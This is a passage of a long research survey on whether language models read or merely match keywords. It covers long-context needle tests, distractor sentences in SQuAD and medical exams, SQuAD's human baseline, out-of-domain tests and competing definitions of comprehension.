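| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1 | 49.0 | 24.5 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 | |

The near-perfect scores on short texts are evidence against the view that these models can only match words, because there were no keywords to match. In a text of 250 tokens, a model might sometimes answer correctly by naming the only person mentioned. But that would seldom work in longer texts, and GPT-4o still scored 98.1 at 1,000 tokens and 95.7 at 4,000, so it must have connected the opera house with Dresden.

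All 13 original models accept texts of at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored no more than half what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, and its score still fell by almost 30 points.

### Putting the match back

Long texts might be hard for reasons other than a lack of shared words, so Modarressi and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with Llama 3.3 70B. They asked some questions directly, using the needle's own keyword. In another version, they kept the original questions but added four names as answer options, one from the needle and three from the haystack.

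| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, repeats the needle's keyword | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-step association | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-step association, with answer options | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two-step association | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two-step association, with answer options | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

The direct questions show that Llama can find a sentence in a long text when the question uses the same words. But they don't isolate the effect of matching words, because Llama can also answer them without knowing where the opera house is.

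The answer options are a better test. All four names occur in the text, so matching them can't single out the right one. It can only lead the model to a few places worth checking, and Llama still has to connect one of those places with Dresden. Guessing doesn't explain the improvement either. If Llama had known 56.2% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, it would have scored about 67%, not 93.1%. In most of the cases where it failed without the options, then, Llama was able to make the association but did not find the sentence. (The options also rule out every other name in the haystack, which must have helped a little.)

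Attention offers a possible explanation. Softmax divides a fixed amount of weight among all the tokens, so a relevant token has to compete with the rest of the text. Suppose it has an attention score of s, and n other tokens each have a score of 0. Its weight is then

e^s ÷ (e^s + n)

In a made-up example, s is 12 for an exact match and 8 for an association. Among 1,000 other tokens, an exact match gets a weight of 0.99 and an association gets 0.75. Among 32,000, those weights fall to 0.84 and 0.09. Real models have many heads and layers, and their scores vary far more than this, but the example shows how a longer text could hide an association while leaving an exact match easy to find.

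Modarressi and colleagues also blame attention. In an experiment that supports this explanation, they kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened the text before it. On two-step questions, Llama's score fell considerably as the text grew, even though the needle was no further from the question.

Llama and GPT-4o also did worse when the needle named the building before the person who lives next to it. These models process text from left to right, so when the building comes first, the vectors for "Semper Opera House" cannot contain anything about Yuki. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the model must then rely on a weaker trace of the building in the vector for Yuki's name.

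Reasoning in writing before answering helped the models only somewhat. At 32,000 tokens, it raised Llama's score from 56.2 to 60.6 on one-step questions and from 25.9 to 34.3 on two-step ones. On the ten hardest question-needle pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 99.9 on short texts and 31.1 at 32,000 tokens. Step-by-step reasoning helps most when a question breaks down into simpler ones, but "Which character has been to Dresden?" is already simple, and the difficulty is finding the sentence that answers it.

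### A misleading word

Modarressi and colleagues also tested what happens when the question's keyword appears in the wrong place, by adding a sentence such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper" far from the needle.

The AddSent distractors that misled BiDAF always contained a wrong answer. This distractor names no character, so a model can't take its answer from it. Adding it still lowered GPT-4o's short-text score from 99.3 to 93.8 and Llama's from 97.3 to 84.4. The longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score shrank from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, even though the 85% was now measured against the lower score.

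Keyword matching alone can't explain these results. A program that only matched words would always pick the newspaper sentence, which contains no name, but GPT-4o usually found Yuki on short texts. Still, the matching word evidently draws attention away from the needle, especially in longer texts. The test is also harder than most real reading, where the relevant sentence usually shares at least some wording with the question.

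### Newer models

GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 79.8 on texts of 32,000 tokens, compared with 69.7 for GPT-4o. But it kept 85% of its short-text score only up to 16,000 tokens, although it accepts texts of up to a million. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested without reasoning, did about as well as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a smaller version of NoLiMa, with texts of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). It used only two facts, that a character is vegan or that a character is lactose intolerant, and worded each in two ways. A one-step question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. A two-step question asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salted cod. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models gave only an answer. Each percentage is based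 on 16 cases, so one mistake lowers the score by about six points.

| Model | One step, 10,000 characters | One step, 500,000 | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 10,000 | Two steps, 500,000 | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | | 88 | 88 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 88 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 75 | | 88 | 38 | |
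| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 69 | 81 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes on one-step questions at any of the 15 text lengths tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 56% at 700,000 characters. On two-step questions, GPT-5 never scored below 88%. Gemini 3 Flash made more mistakes, but it did no worse at a million characters than at 10,000, so text length probably didn't cause them.

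The smaller test seems much easier than the original, which may explain some of the apparent improvement on the 2025 results. GPT-4o got 94% and 88% of the two kinds of question right at 500,000 characters, but scored only 56.0 on the original test at a similar length. It is fairer to compare models on the same test, where GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on the longest texts and Gemini 3 Flash did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on two-step questions. At least some models from after mid-2025 can find a simple association in a very long text.

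A search turned up no NoLiMa scores for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. The 2025 scores are weak evidence of how these models would perform, because GPT-5 had already improved so much.

The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark for texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% for texts of up to a million. The benchmark is probably a form of MRCR, which *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes. In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation in which a user has asked for essays, poems and so on, and has to reproduce the reply to one of the requests. Because the request identifies the right reply, matching words can help a great deal.

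A model can score high with such keys and low without them. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four small open models on both kinds of task. Qwen3-4B averaged 99.6% when it had to find one exact key among many similar ones, in texts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. It averaged 16.1% on NoLiMa, even though those texts were no longer than 32,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable and may well do better on NoLiMa, but the eight-needle result can't show whether it does.

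### Finding the evidence and using it

The experiment with answer options suggests that Llama's main problem on NoLiMa was finding the relevant sentence. Zhang and colleagues raised scores without any new training, which is further evidence for this.

The method changes how the model represents positions. Most current models rotate each token's vectors by angles that depend on its position, so the dot product of two tokens' vectors also reflects how far apart the tokens are. Over long distances, the faster rotations go through many full turns and no longer give a consistent signal. The method first measures how strongly a few selected attention heads connect the question to each sentence. It then shortens the apparent distance across weakly connected sentences, which brings the relevant ones closer to the question.

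Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa rose from 28.5% to 46.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 16.1% to 25.1%. The models were given no new information about opera houses or diets, so they must already have known enough to answer some of the questions they had failed. Only part of the gain comes from picking out the relevant sentences, since STRING, an earlier method that adjusts positions the same way for every question, raised the two averages to 33.1% and 22.9%. Even with the better method, both models failed on more than half the questions.

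A model can also find the evidence and then fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. They tested separately whether the model could recite both word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems from MMLU, about as many as without the extra text, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

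Accuracy also fell when the extra text was only spaces, and when Du and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the extra text. Distracting words can't be the cause in those cases. Some of the decline on NoLiMa could therefore come from length itself, which may make it harder to connect the opera house with Dresden even after the model has found the sentence. That difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the decline for Llama 3.3 70B, which still made the connection for 93.1% of the one-step questions at 32,000 tokens when it was given answer options.

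The title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper refers to a different bottleneck, the search that selects text for the language model. Many systems don't give the model the whole text. Instead, a separate search program turns the question and each piece of text into vectors and passes on only the pieces whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Banerjee and colleagues tested such a program on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. Its top ten pieces included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

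On their version of NoLiMa, the program had particular trouble with two-step questions. To be sure of including the evidence, it had to return about a fifth of the text (about 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text and more than 202,000 of a million-character one). One-step questions needed much less, presumably because a vector for "fish-based meals" is closer to one for a sentence about a vegan than a vector for "brandade" is. So even if the language model no longer needs shared words or close synonyms, the system around it may still need them.

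### Word overlap in the models' internal vectors

Search programs of this kind work well only if sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences. Each set has an original a, a paraphrase p with the same meaning, and a distractor d that shares many of the original's words but means something else. A model passes if

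distance(a, p) < distance(a, d) and distance(a, p) < distance(p, d)

where each distance is between vectors that stand for whole sentences. The team ran the test at every layer of several models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

Shared words misled the models at all depths, though less in the later layers. Training a model to follow instructions mainly improved the later layers and did not remove the problem. Models trained to produce sentence vectors for search were almost perfect when the distractor differed from the original in a name, but struggled when it differed in an attribute, such as a colour, or in how two things were related.

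Still, these results don't show that the models answer questions by matching words. Rizwan and colleagues compressed each sentence into a single vector by averaging its token vectors or taking the last one. A language model answering a question can attend to every token separately, so it may have information about relations that the single vector loses. The results apply most directly to search programs, which compare single vectors.

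### Irrelevant sentences in medical questions

The newest distractor experiments use datasets other than SQuAD. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each added sentence repeats wording from a wrong option, whereas AddSent's sentences repeat wording from the question. In one example, the right answer is smudge cells and a wrong option is teardrop cells. When they added "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers," Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to teardrop cells.

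Nine open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, lost between 19 and 32 points. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of the altered questions and judged that the right answer had not changed in any of them. The models also chose the intended wrong option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before.

The loss was this large partly because Hong and colleagues selected the most misleading sentences. A language model wrote eight for each wrong option, and the team kept the one that most strongly pushed that same model towards a wrong answer. On an earlier set of similar distractors, the nine models lost only 7 to 13 points.

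Hong and colleagues then tested whether the added sentence itself was responsible. Four models averaged 40.8% when the sentence pointed to a wrong option and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. When the team blocked all attention to the sentence, the averages were 64.4% and 65.0%, close to the normal score. An irrelevant sentence could therefore raise or lower the models' scores, depending on which option it pointed to.

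Reasoning in writing before answering only partly protected models from the effect of the added sentences. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it scored 77.5% on the original questions and 57.0% on the versions with added sentences. In the parrot example, Llama wrote that the feathers were a red herring, then used them as a clue and arrived at teardrop cells.

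## What do these results say about benchmark scores and about comprehension?

In January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba announced that their systems had done at least as well as people on SQuAD. Microsoft's system had an exact match score of 82.650 and Alibaba's 82.440, against 82.304 for people. Headlines included Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba Cloud quoted Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, calling the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension." Microsoft said its AI could read a document and answer questions about it as well as a person.

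The companies drew a conclusion about reading from a test score. The experiments on keyword matching mostly give reason to doubt that conclusion, but the comparison of scores had separate problems.

### Where the human score comes from

SQuAD's human score measures how often different crowdworkers marked the same words. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that SQuAD's creators paid these workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions in two minutes, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question.

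Some of the workers' "errors" were reasonable answers. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) cites a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker marked "Edinburgh" and two marked "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. Full Fact also quotes the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to check the dataset's quality, not to measure how well people read.

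The scoring also slightly favours models, so a model that behaved exactly like a crowdworker would beat the human score. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question. They compared a model's answer with all of them, but a person's answer only with the other people's, which could be as few as two. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and everyone picks one at random. A person then has a 75% chance of matching at least one of two other answers, while a model that picks in the same way has an 87.5% chance of matching at least one of three.

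Other ways of measuring human performance give quite different results. Using a different method, *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, about ten points below the figure from SQuAD's creators. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues report a higher score. They answered about 1,000 of the questions themselves, after each had practised on 500 training questions and compared their answers with the references. They averaged 95.1 F1, about four points above the official figure of 91.2. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) warns that a human score is usually an average over people who differ in age, concentration, interest and knowledge of the subject.

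The announcements of January 2018 were therefore premature even as claims about the score. They were based on exact match, which is harsher than F1 on people who mark a few extra words. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no model passed the official human F1 until September 2018. But XLNet, from 2019, scored 95.1 F1, the same as Miller and colleagues scored after practicing. By then it was fair to say that a model did as well as careful people on SQuAD.

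An Associated Press story, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), describes a mistake Microsoft's system made at the time of the announcement. Asked which Carolina Panthers football player had the most interceptions in the 2015 season, the system chose Josh Norman, who had four, over Kurt Coleman, who had seven. The passage mentions interceptions by both players, so a reader can't choose between them by answer type or shared words and has to use the word "most".

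### What an average can hide

Mistakes like this one may be rare or common among the questions that matching cannot answer, and an average score doesn't reveal which. Suppose that a program could answer 80% of a test's questions by matching keywords, and that the other 20% require more. Two imaginary models could then have the same average:

| | Questions open to matching (80%) | Other questions (20%) | Average |
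|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 88 |
| Model B | 87 | 92 | 88 |

Model A does very well on questions that keyword matching can answer and much worse on those it can't. Model B makes a few mistakes on both kinds, but does slightly better on the questions that require more than matching. A leaderboard would show the two models tied, even though the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a model uses the relations between words.

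The average does set a limit. If A is the average and h is the share of questions that matching cannot answer, then even a model with a perfect score on all the other questions must score at least

100 − (100 − A) ÷ h

on the questions that matching cannot answer. With an average of 88 and a share of 20%, the minimum is 40. With XLNet's average of 95.1, it is 75.5. But if only 5% of the questions require more than matching, the minimum for XLNet falls to 2, and its average says almost nothing about them.

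A lot depends on the share of SQuAD questions that require more than matching words, which nobody has measured well. The small sample that Sugawara, Inui and colleagues labelled by hand suggests that the share is nearly half, excluding ambiguous questions and those with only one possible answer. If that is right, XLNet must have scored about 90 or more on these questions to reach 95 overall. This favours the benchmark, since a program that could only match words would fall far short of 95. Models may still be able to answer some of these questions using other shortcuts, such as matching the answer type.

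Reporting scores separately for questions with high and low lexical overlap would be a simple improvement. BiDAF's real results look rather like Model A's. Its F1 was much higher on the questions that Sugawara, Inui and colleagues classed as easy than on the hard ones. BERT's scores on ordinary and low-overlap questions were much closer together, though Shinoda and colleagues divided the questions differently.

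Rajpurkar and colleagues proposed something similar, a measure called syntactic divergence, when they released SQuAD. They start from a word that occurs in both the question and the answer sentence, and trace the grammatical path from it to the question word in the question and to the answer in the sentence. The divergence is the number of steps they must add or delete to turn one path into the other, using the shared word that gives the lowest number. "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak" have a divergence of 0, because "who" and "students" have the same grammatical role.

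Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the F1 of their logistic regression fell as divergence rose, while people's scores stayed about the same. They suggested that the size of such a fall could show how far a model was generalising in the right way. The comparison with people is essential because some groups of questions are harder for everyone. For example, the logistic regression scored 72.1 when the answer was a date and 31.2 when it was a verb phrase. People's scores also fell, from 93.9 to 82.4, so about 11 points of the model's 41-point drop could come from the questions, or from disagreement about which words to mark.

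Separate scores would still miss some failures, because ordinary passages seldom contain distractors like those that misled models most. Gardner (2019) concluded that the reading benchmarks of the time were "insufficient to convince a reasonable researcher that machines can read." He proposed testing one model on many datasets at once and building test sets with no matching training set, so that a model couldn't learn the patterns peculiar to each dataset.

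### New tests in the style of SQuAD

Miller and colleagues tried something close to this. They built four new test sets using SQuAD's original instructions, time limits and inflation-adjusted pay, and its original code where they could. One set used new Wikipedia articles, and the other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set had between 7,900 and 10,100 questions. They then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's leaderboard on these sets without further training.

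A model's score can fall on a new test for three reasons:

fall in score = effect of tuning to the old test + effect of the new kind of text + chance

Some of the progress might have been specific to the test questions, because researchers had submitted models to the same hidden test set for years and kept the changes that raised their scores. The new Wikipedia set isolates the effect of this tuning, because the kind of text is the same and chance accounts for only about 0.6 points either way.

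On the new Wikipedia test, the models' scores fell by only 1.5 F1 points on average. Miller and colleagues' own score fell by 2.7, so the new questions may have been slightly harder. Later models' scores on the new test kept rising almost in step with their scores on the old one, whereas they would have levelled off if the models had been tuned to the old test. Whatever the models had learned also worked on unseen Wikipedia passages and questions.

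The models did worse on other kinds of text. Their F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. When Miller and colleagues answered the questions themselves, their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The table gives F1 for some of the models (XLNet-123 is a variant of XLNet).

| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia articles | Amazon reviews |
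|---|---|---|---|
| People, after practice | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT, larger version | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

XLNet scored as well as people on both sets of Wikipedia questions but ten points lower than they did on questions about Amazon reviews. This weakens the claim that it read as well as a person, because the reviews are ordinary English and people found the questions about them no harder than the new Wikipedia ones.

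Two models with nearly the same benchmark score can perform differently on other text. XLNet and XLNet-123 scored within 0.2 points of each other on SQuAD but four points apart on Amazon reviews. On New York Times articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match, far more than XLNet-123, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

Still, SQuAD scores were useful for comparing models, since models that did better on SQuAD nearly always did better on the new sets too. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews, so the better models lost less when the text changed. BiDAF lost 21.0 points and BERT lost 11.9.

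The study doesn't show that keyword matching caused the losses. Miller and colleagues tested several explanations by taking a model's SQuAD score for each type of question and calculating what its average would be with the new set's mixture of types. On Reddit, where the actual loss was 14.0 points, the change in answer types predicted a loss of two or three points, and the change in syntactic divergence predicted 1.9. They did not test lexical overlap. More questions on Reddit and Amazon required outside knowledge to connect the question's words with the passage's (about 20%, up from 8% in SQuAD), which would make matching harder, but changes in the kind of reasoning required, including this one, predicted almost no loss.

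They also ran their models on Jia and Liang's AddSent distractors. SQuAD scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the models' scores on Amazon reviews, but only about 73% on AddSent. Resistance to distractors thus seems partly independent of what SQuAD measures, so it makes sense to test it separately.

### From shortcuts to a lack of comprehension

Many researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the distractor experiments than that SQuAD scores are incomplete. Ho and colleagues, for example, cite Jia and Liang as having shown that models "do not understand natural language precisely." Written out in full, the argument would go roughly like this:

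1. A reader who understands a passage gives the same answer when synonyms replace some of its words, and ignores added sentences that have nothing to do with the question.
2. Models such as BiDAF and BERT often fail to do this.
3. They fail because they find answers by matching keywords.
4. They find their correct answers in the same way.
5. Finding an answer by matching keywords is not understanding.

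If all five are true, the models do not understand the passages even when they answer correctly.

The argument is attractive because its first statement requires no theory of what goes on in a reader's mind. It assumes only that understanding depends on what a text means, so if the meaning stays the same, the answer should too. But distractors also mislead people a little, so the standard should be that a reader who understands the text loses little accuracy when distractors are added.

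By that standard, the models clearly fail with distractors. The evidence from synonyms is weaker, because they lowered BERT's performance much less than distractors did, and some of them probably changed the meaning.

Inferring keyword matching from a model's failure is less secure. Ho and colleagues call poor performance on misleading or unfamiliar data the most important side effect of learning shortcuts, but poor performance can have other causes. In one test they describe, a model read "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and was asked "Who is not an actor?" It answered Mark. The model may have taken the name beside the matching word, or it may have compared the sentences properly and mishandled "not". The best evidence for keyword matching comes from tests that change little except where the matching words are, such as Gan and Ng's, which reworded questions using words found near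 a wrong answer.

### Is the text too strange?

Defenders of the models can reply that text with deleted or shuffled words is unlike anything in the training data, so results on it may reveal little about how the models read normal sentences.

This is a good reply to the ablation experiments, whether the models succeed or fail in them. It doesn't affect the narrower conclusion of *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, which is about what the questions require rather than how a model reads.

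The reply is weaker against tests in normal English. Crowdworkers had corrected the grammar of AddSent's distractors, though Ho and colleagues still class the resulting passages as unnatural. They class Gan and Ng's reworded questions as natural, and people wrote the Amazon reviews for each other. All of these texts may also differ from SQuAD's training data, which may well be why the models did worse. But people handled these texts without extra training. If a model needs training on each new kind of text, it reads differently from people, even when we understand why its performance dropped.

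### People match words too

People also use shared words to find the right part of a passage, so matching words doesn't prove that a model fails to understand what it reads.

That is true but incomplete, because a shared word can be necessary for finding an answer without being enough to settle it. The reader also has to check how the words relate, and the models' choices suggest that they often don't. In Jia and Liang's test, nearly all the new errors made by the models they examined were spans from the added sentence, compared with only about a quarter of the new errors made by people.

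People's scores on ordinary questions fit this too. They stayed about the same as syntactic divergence rose, and Mikula and colleagues found that they hardly depended on how many words the question shared with the passage. This suggests that people can manage when a question shares few words with the passage or differs from it in grammar, although accuracy scores don't show how people search.

### Matching only where it works

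A model might also match keywords on the questions where that gives the right answer and use a more demanding method on the rest. In that case, the fourth statement in the argument, that models find their correct answers in the same way as their wrong ones, would be false.

BiDAF answered many questions whose answer was outside the best-matching sentence, and BERT still found most answers without the lexical words shared by the question and passage. So the fact that BERT matches keywords on some questions doesn't show that it never understands a sentence.

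But a reader who switches between methods has to notice when the easy one, keyword matching, stops working. It fails on distractor sentences, which often misled BiDAF and BERT. These models seem to have some ability to use relations between words, but they apply it unreliably. We can't tell from a single correct answer which method produced it. Asking for the same information in different words would help, because a model that had understood the passage should get both versions right.

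### Old failures and new models

Bowman objects when researchers cite Jia and Liang's results against newer systems. Bowman uses the term "underclaiming" for this and other ways researchers imply that the best systems are less capable than they are.

Other papers also test older models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None of them tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. The typical gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Readers of the literature at the time would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. For example, on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right.

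Bowman thinks underestimating models does practical harm. If researchers tell a company that its system doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the system works, it has little reason to believe them when they warn that the system is biased. Underestimating current models also makes it harder to prepare for what more capable ones will do.

The suggested remedy is for authors who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. In most of the SQuAD evidence, the model that failed was BiDAF or BERT, both far weaker than current models, and AddSent and TASA were designed to mislead. Miller and colleagues' tests were not designed to mislead, but the models they tested are just as old.

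The old results still hold despite this reply. BiDAF and BERT did follow distractors, and their SQuAD scores did overstate how well they would read other text. But the reply does show that extending the conclusion to language models in general requires testing them. Results such as NoLiMa's and EXCISE's show that shared words can still help or mislead some newer models, though these results come from different tasks, and many of the models tested now have better successors.

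### What counts as comprehension

The argument's last claim, that matching keywords is not understanding, is hard to judge without a definition of understanding. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers had skipped defining it. When models did too well on a dataset, researchers usually wrote harder questions, such as ones that require combining several sentences. Dunietz and colleagues think difficulty is a poor guide for choosing questions, because a hard question may have little to do with what anyone needs a system to know. People also seldom write questions whose answers seem obvious to them, although a system that lacked those answers would be missing much of the text.

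They propose deciding first what a reader should take away from a text, then testing all of it. For stories, they base their list on psychological research into what people keep track of as they read:

- where people and things are at each point, and where events happen
- which events happen, and in what order
- how events and conditions cause other events
- how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions

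They call this a template of understanding and regard it as a minimum. In one of their example stories, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks, and runs straight back inside. A reader should know that Rover went in because being inside would keep him dry, and that he would rather not get rained on. The story states neither. In SQuAD's format a model can only mark words in the passage, so neither could be the answer to a question.

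Dunietz and colleagues tried the idea on XLNet. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, the set of English exam questions. These formed 98 groups, each with at least two wordings of the same question. Many of the wrong options used words from the passage, especially words found near those in the question, so keyword matching would often lead to a wrong answer.

In one story, a man gets a ride home by pretending to guide the driver, Mr. Green, to a hotel. One question asks how the man's directions turned out. The four options rearrange the same few words. For example, one says the directions led to where the man wanted to go, and another says they led to where Mr. Green wanted to go. Counting shared words can't distinguish these options, because the answer depends on who directed whom and where each of them wanted to go.

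| | Single questions | All wordings right |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| People | 96% | 93% |
| Guessing | 15% | 4% |

XLNet had scored 81.75% on RACE's own questions. In the second column, an answer counts as correct only if the reworded question was also answered correctly. If XLNet's answers to the two wordings had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). If it had always got both right or both wrong, its score would have stayed at 37%. It scored 20%, much closer to 14%, while people's scores fell by only three points. Many of XLNet's correct answers therefore did not reflect a stable grasp of the story.

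This was a pilot study, with two stories, two people and one model. Under Bowman's rule, we should add that XLNet dates from 2019 and that the options were partly designed to make models like it choose wrong answers. The result doesn't tell us how current models would do. But the study gives an example of a test built after deciding what it should measure. It also shows that "comprehension" can mean several things, and that the SQuAD experiments tell us much more about some of them than others.

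If comprehension means answering questions about a text as well as people do, these results measure it directly. XLNet met this standard on Wikipedia passages but not on product reviews.

Comprehension could also mean working out who did what to whom in a sentence, rather than noticing which words it contains. Distractors and reworded questions test this fairly well. BiDAF and BERT had some of this ability but often failed to use it when a wrong sentence matched the question's wording.

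Dunietz and colleagues want a more demanding definition of comprehension, one that requires the reader to build a connected picture of events. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* draws on a similar theory from psychology, in which readers first form ideas from the text and then connect them into a consistent whole. BERT lost about one point on SQuAD when the sentences were in random order, so the questions hardly ever depend on the order of events. A model could therefore do well or badly on them whether or not it had such a picture.

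Finally, some researchers define meaning as a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman discusses Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning in this sense. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it can't be used to predict how well such a system will do on text-only tasks. A model trained only on text could ignore every distractor, handle every synonym and answer every question about Mr. Green, and by this definition it would still not have learned what the words mean. Experiments on shared words therefore can't provide evidence for or against comprehension of this kind.
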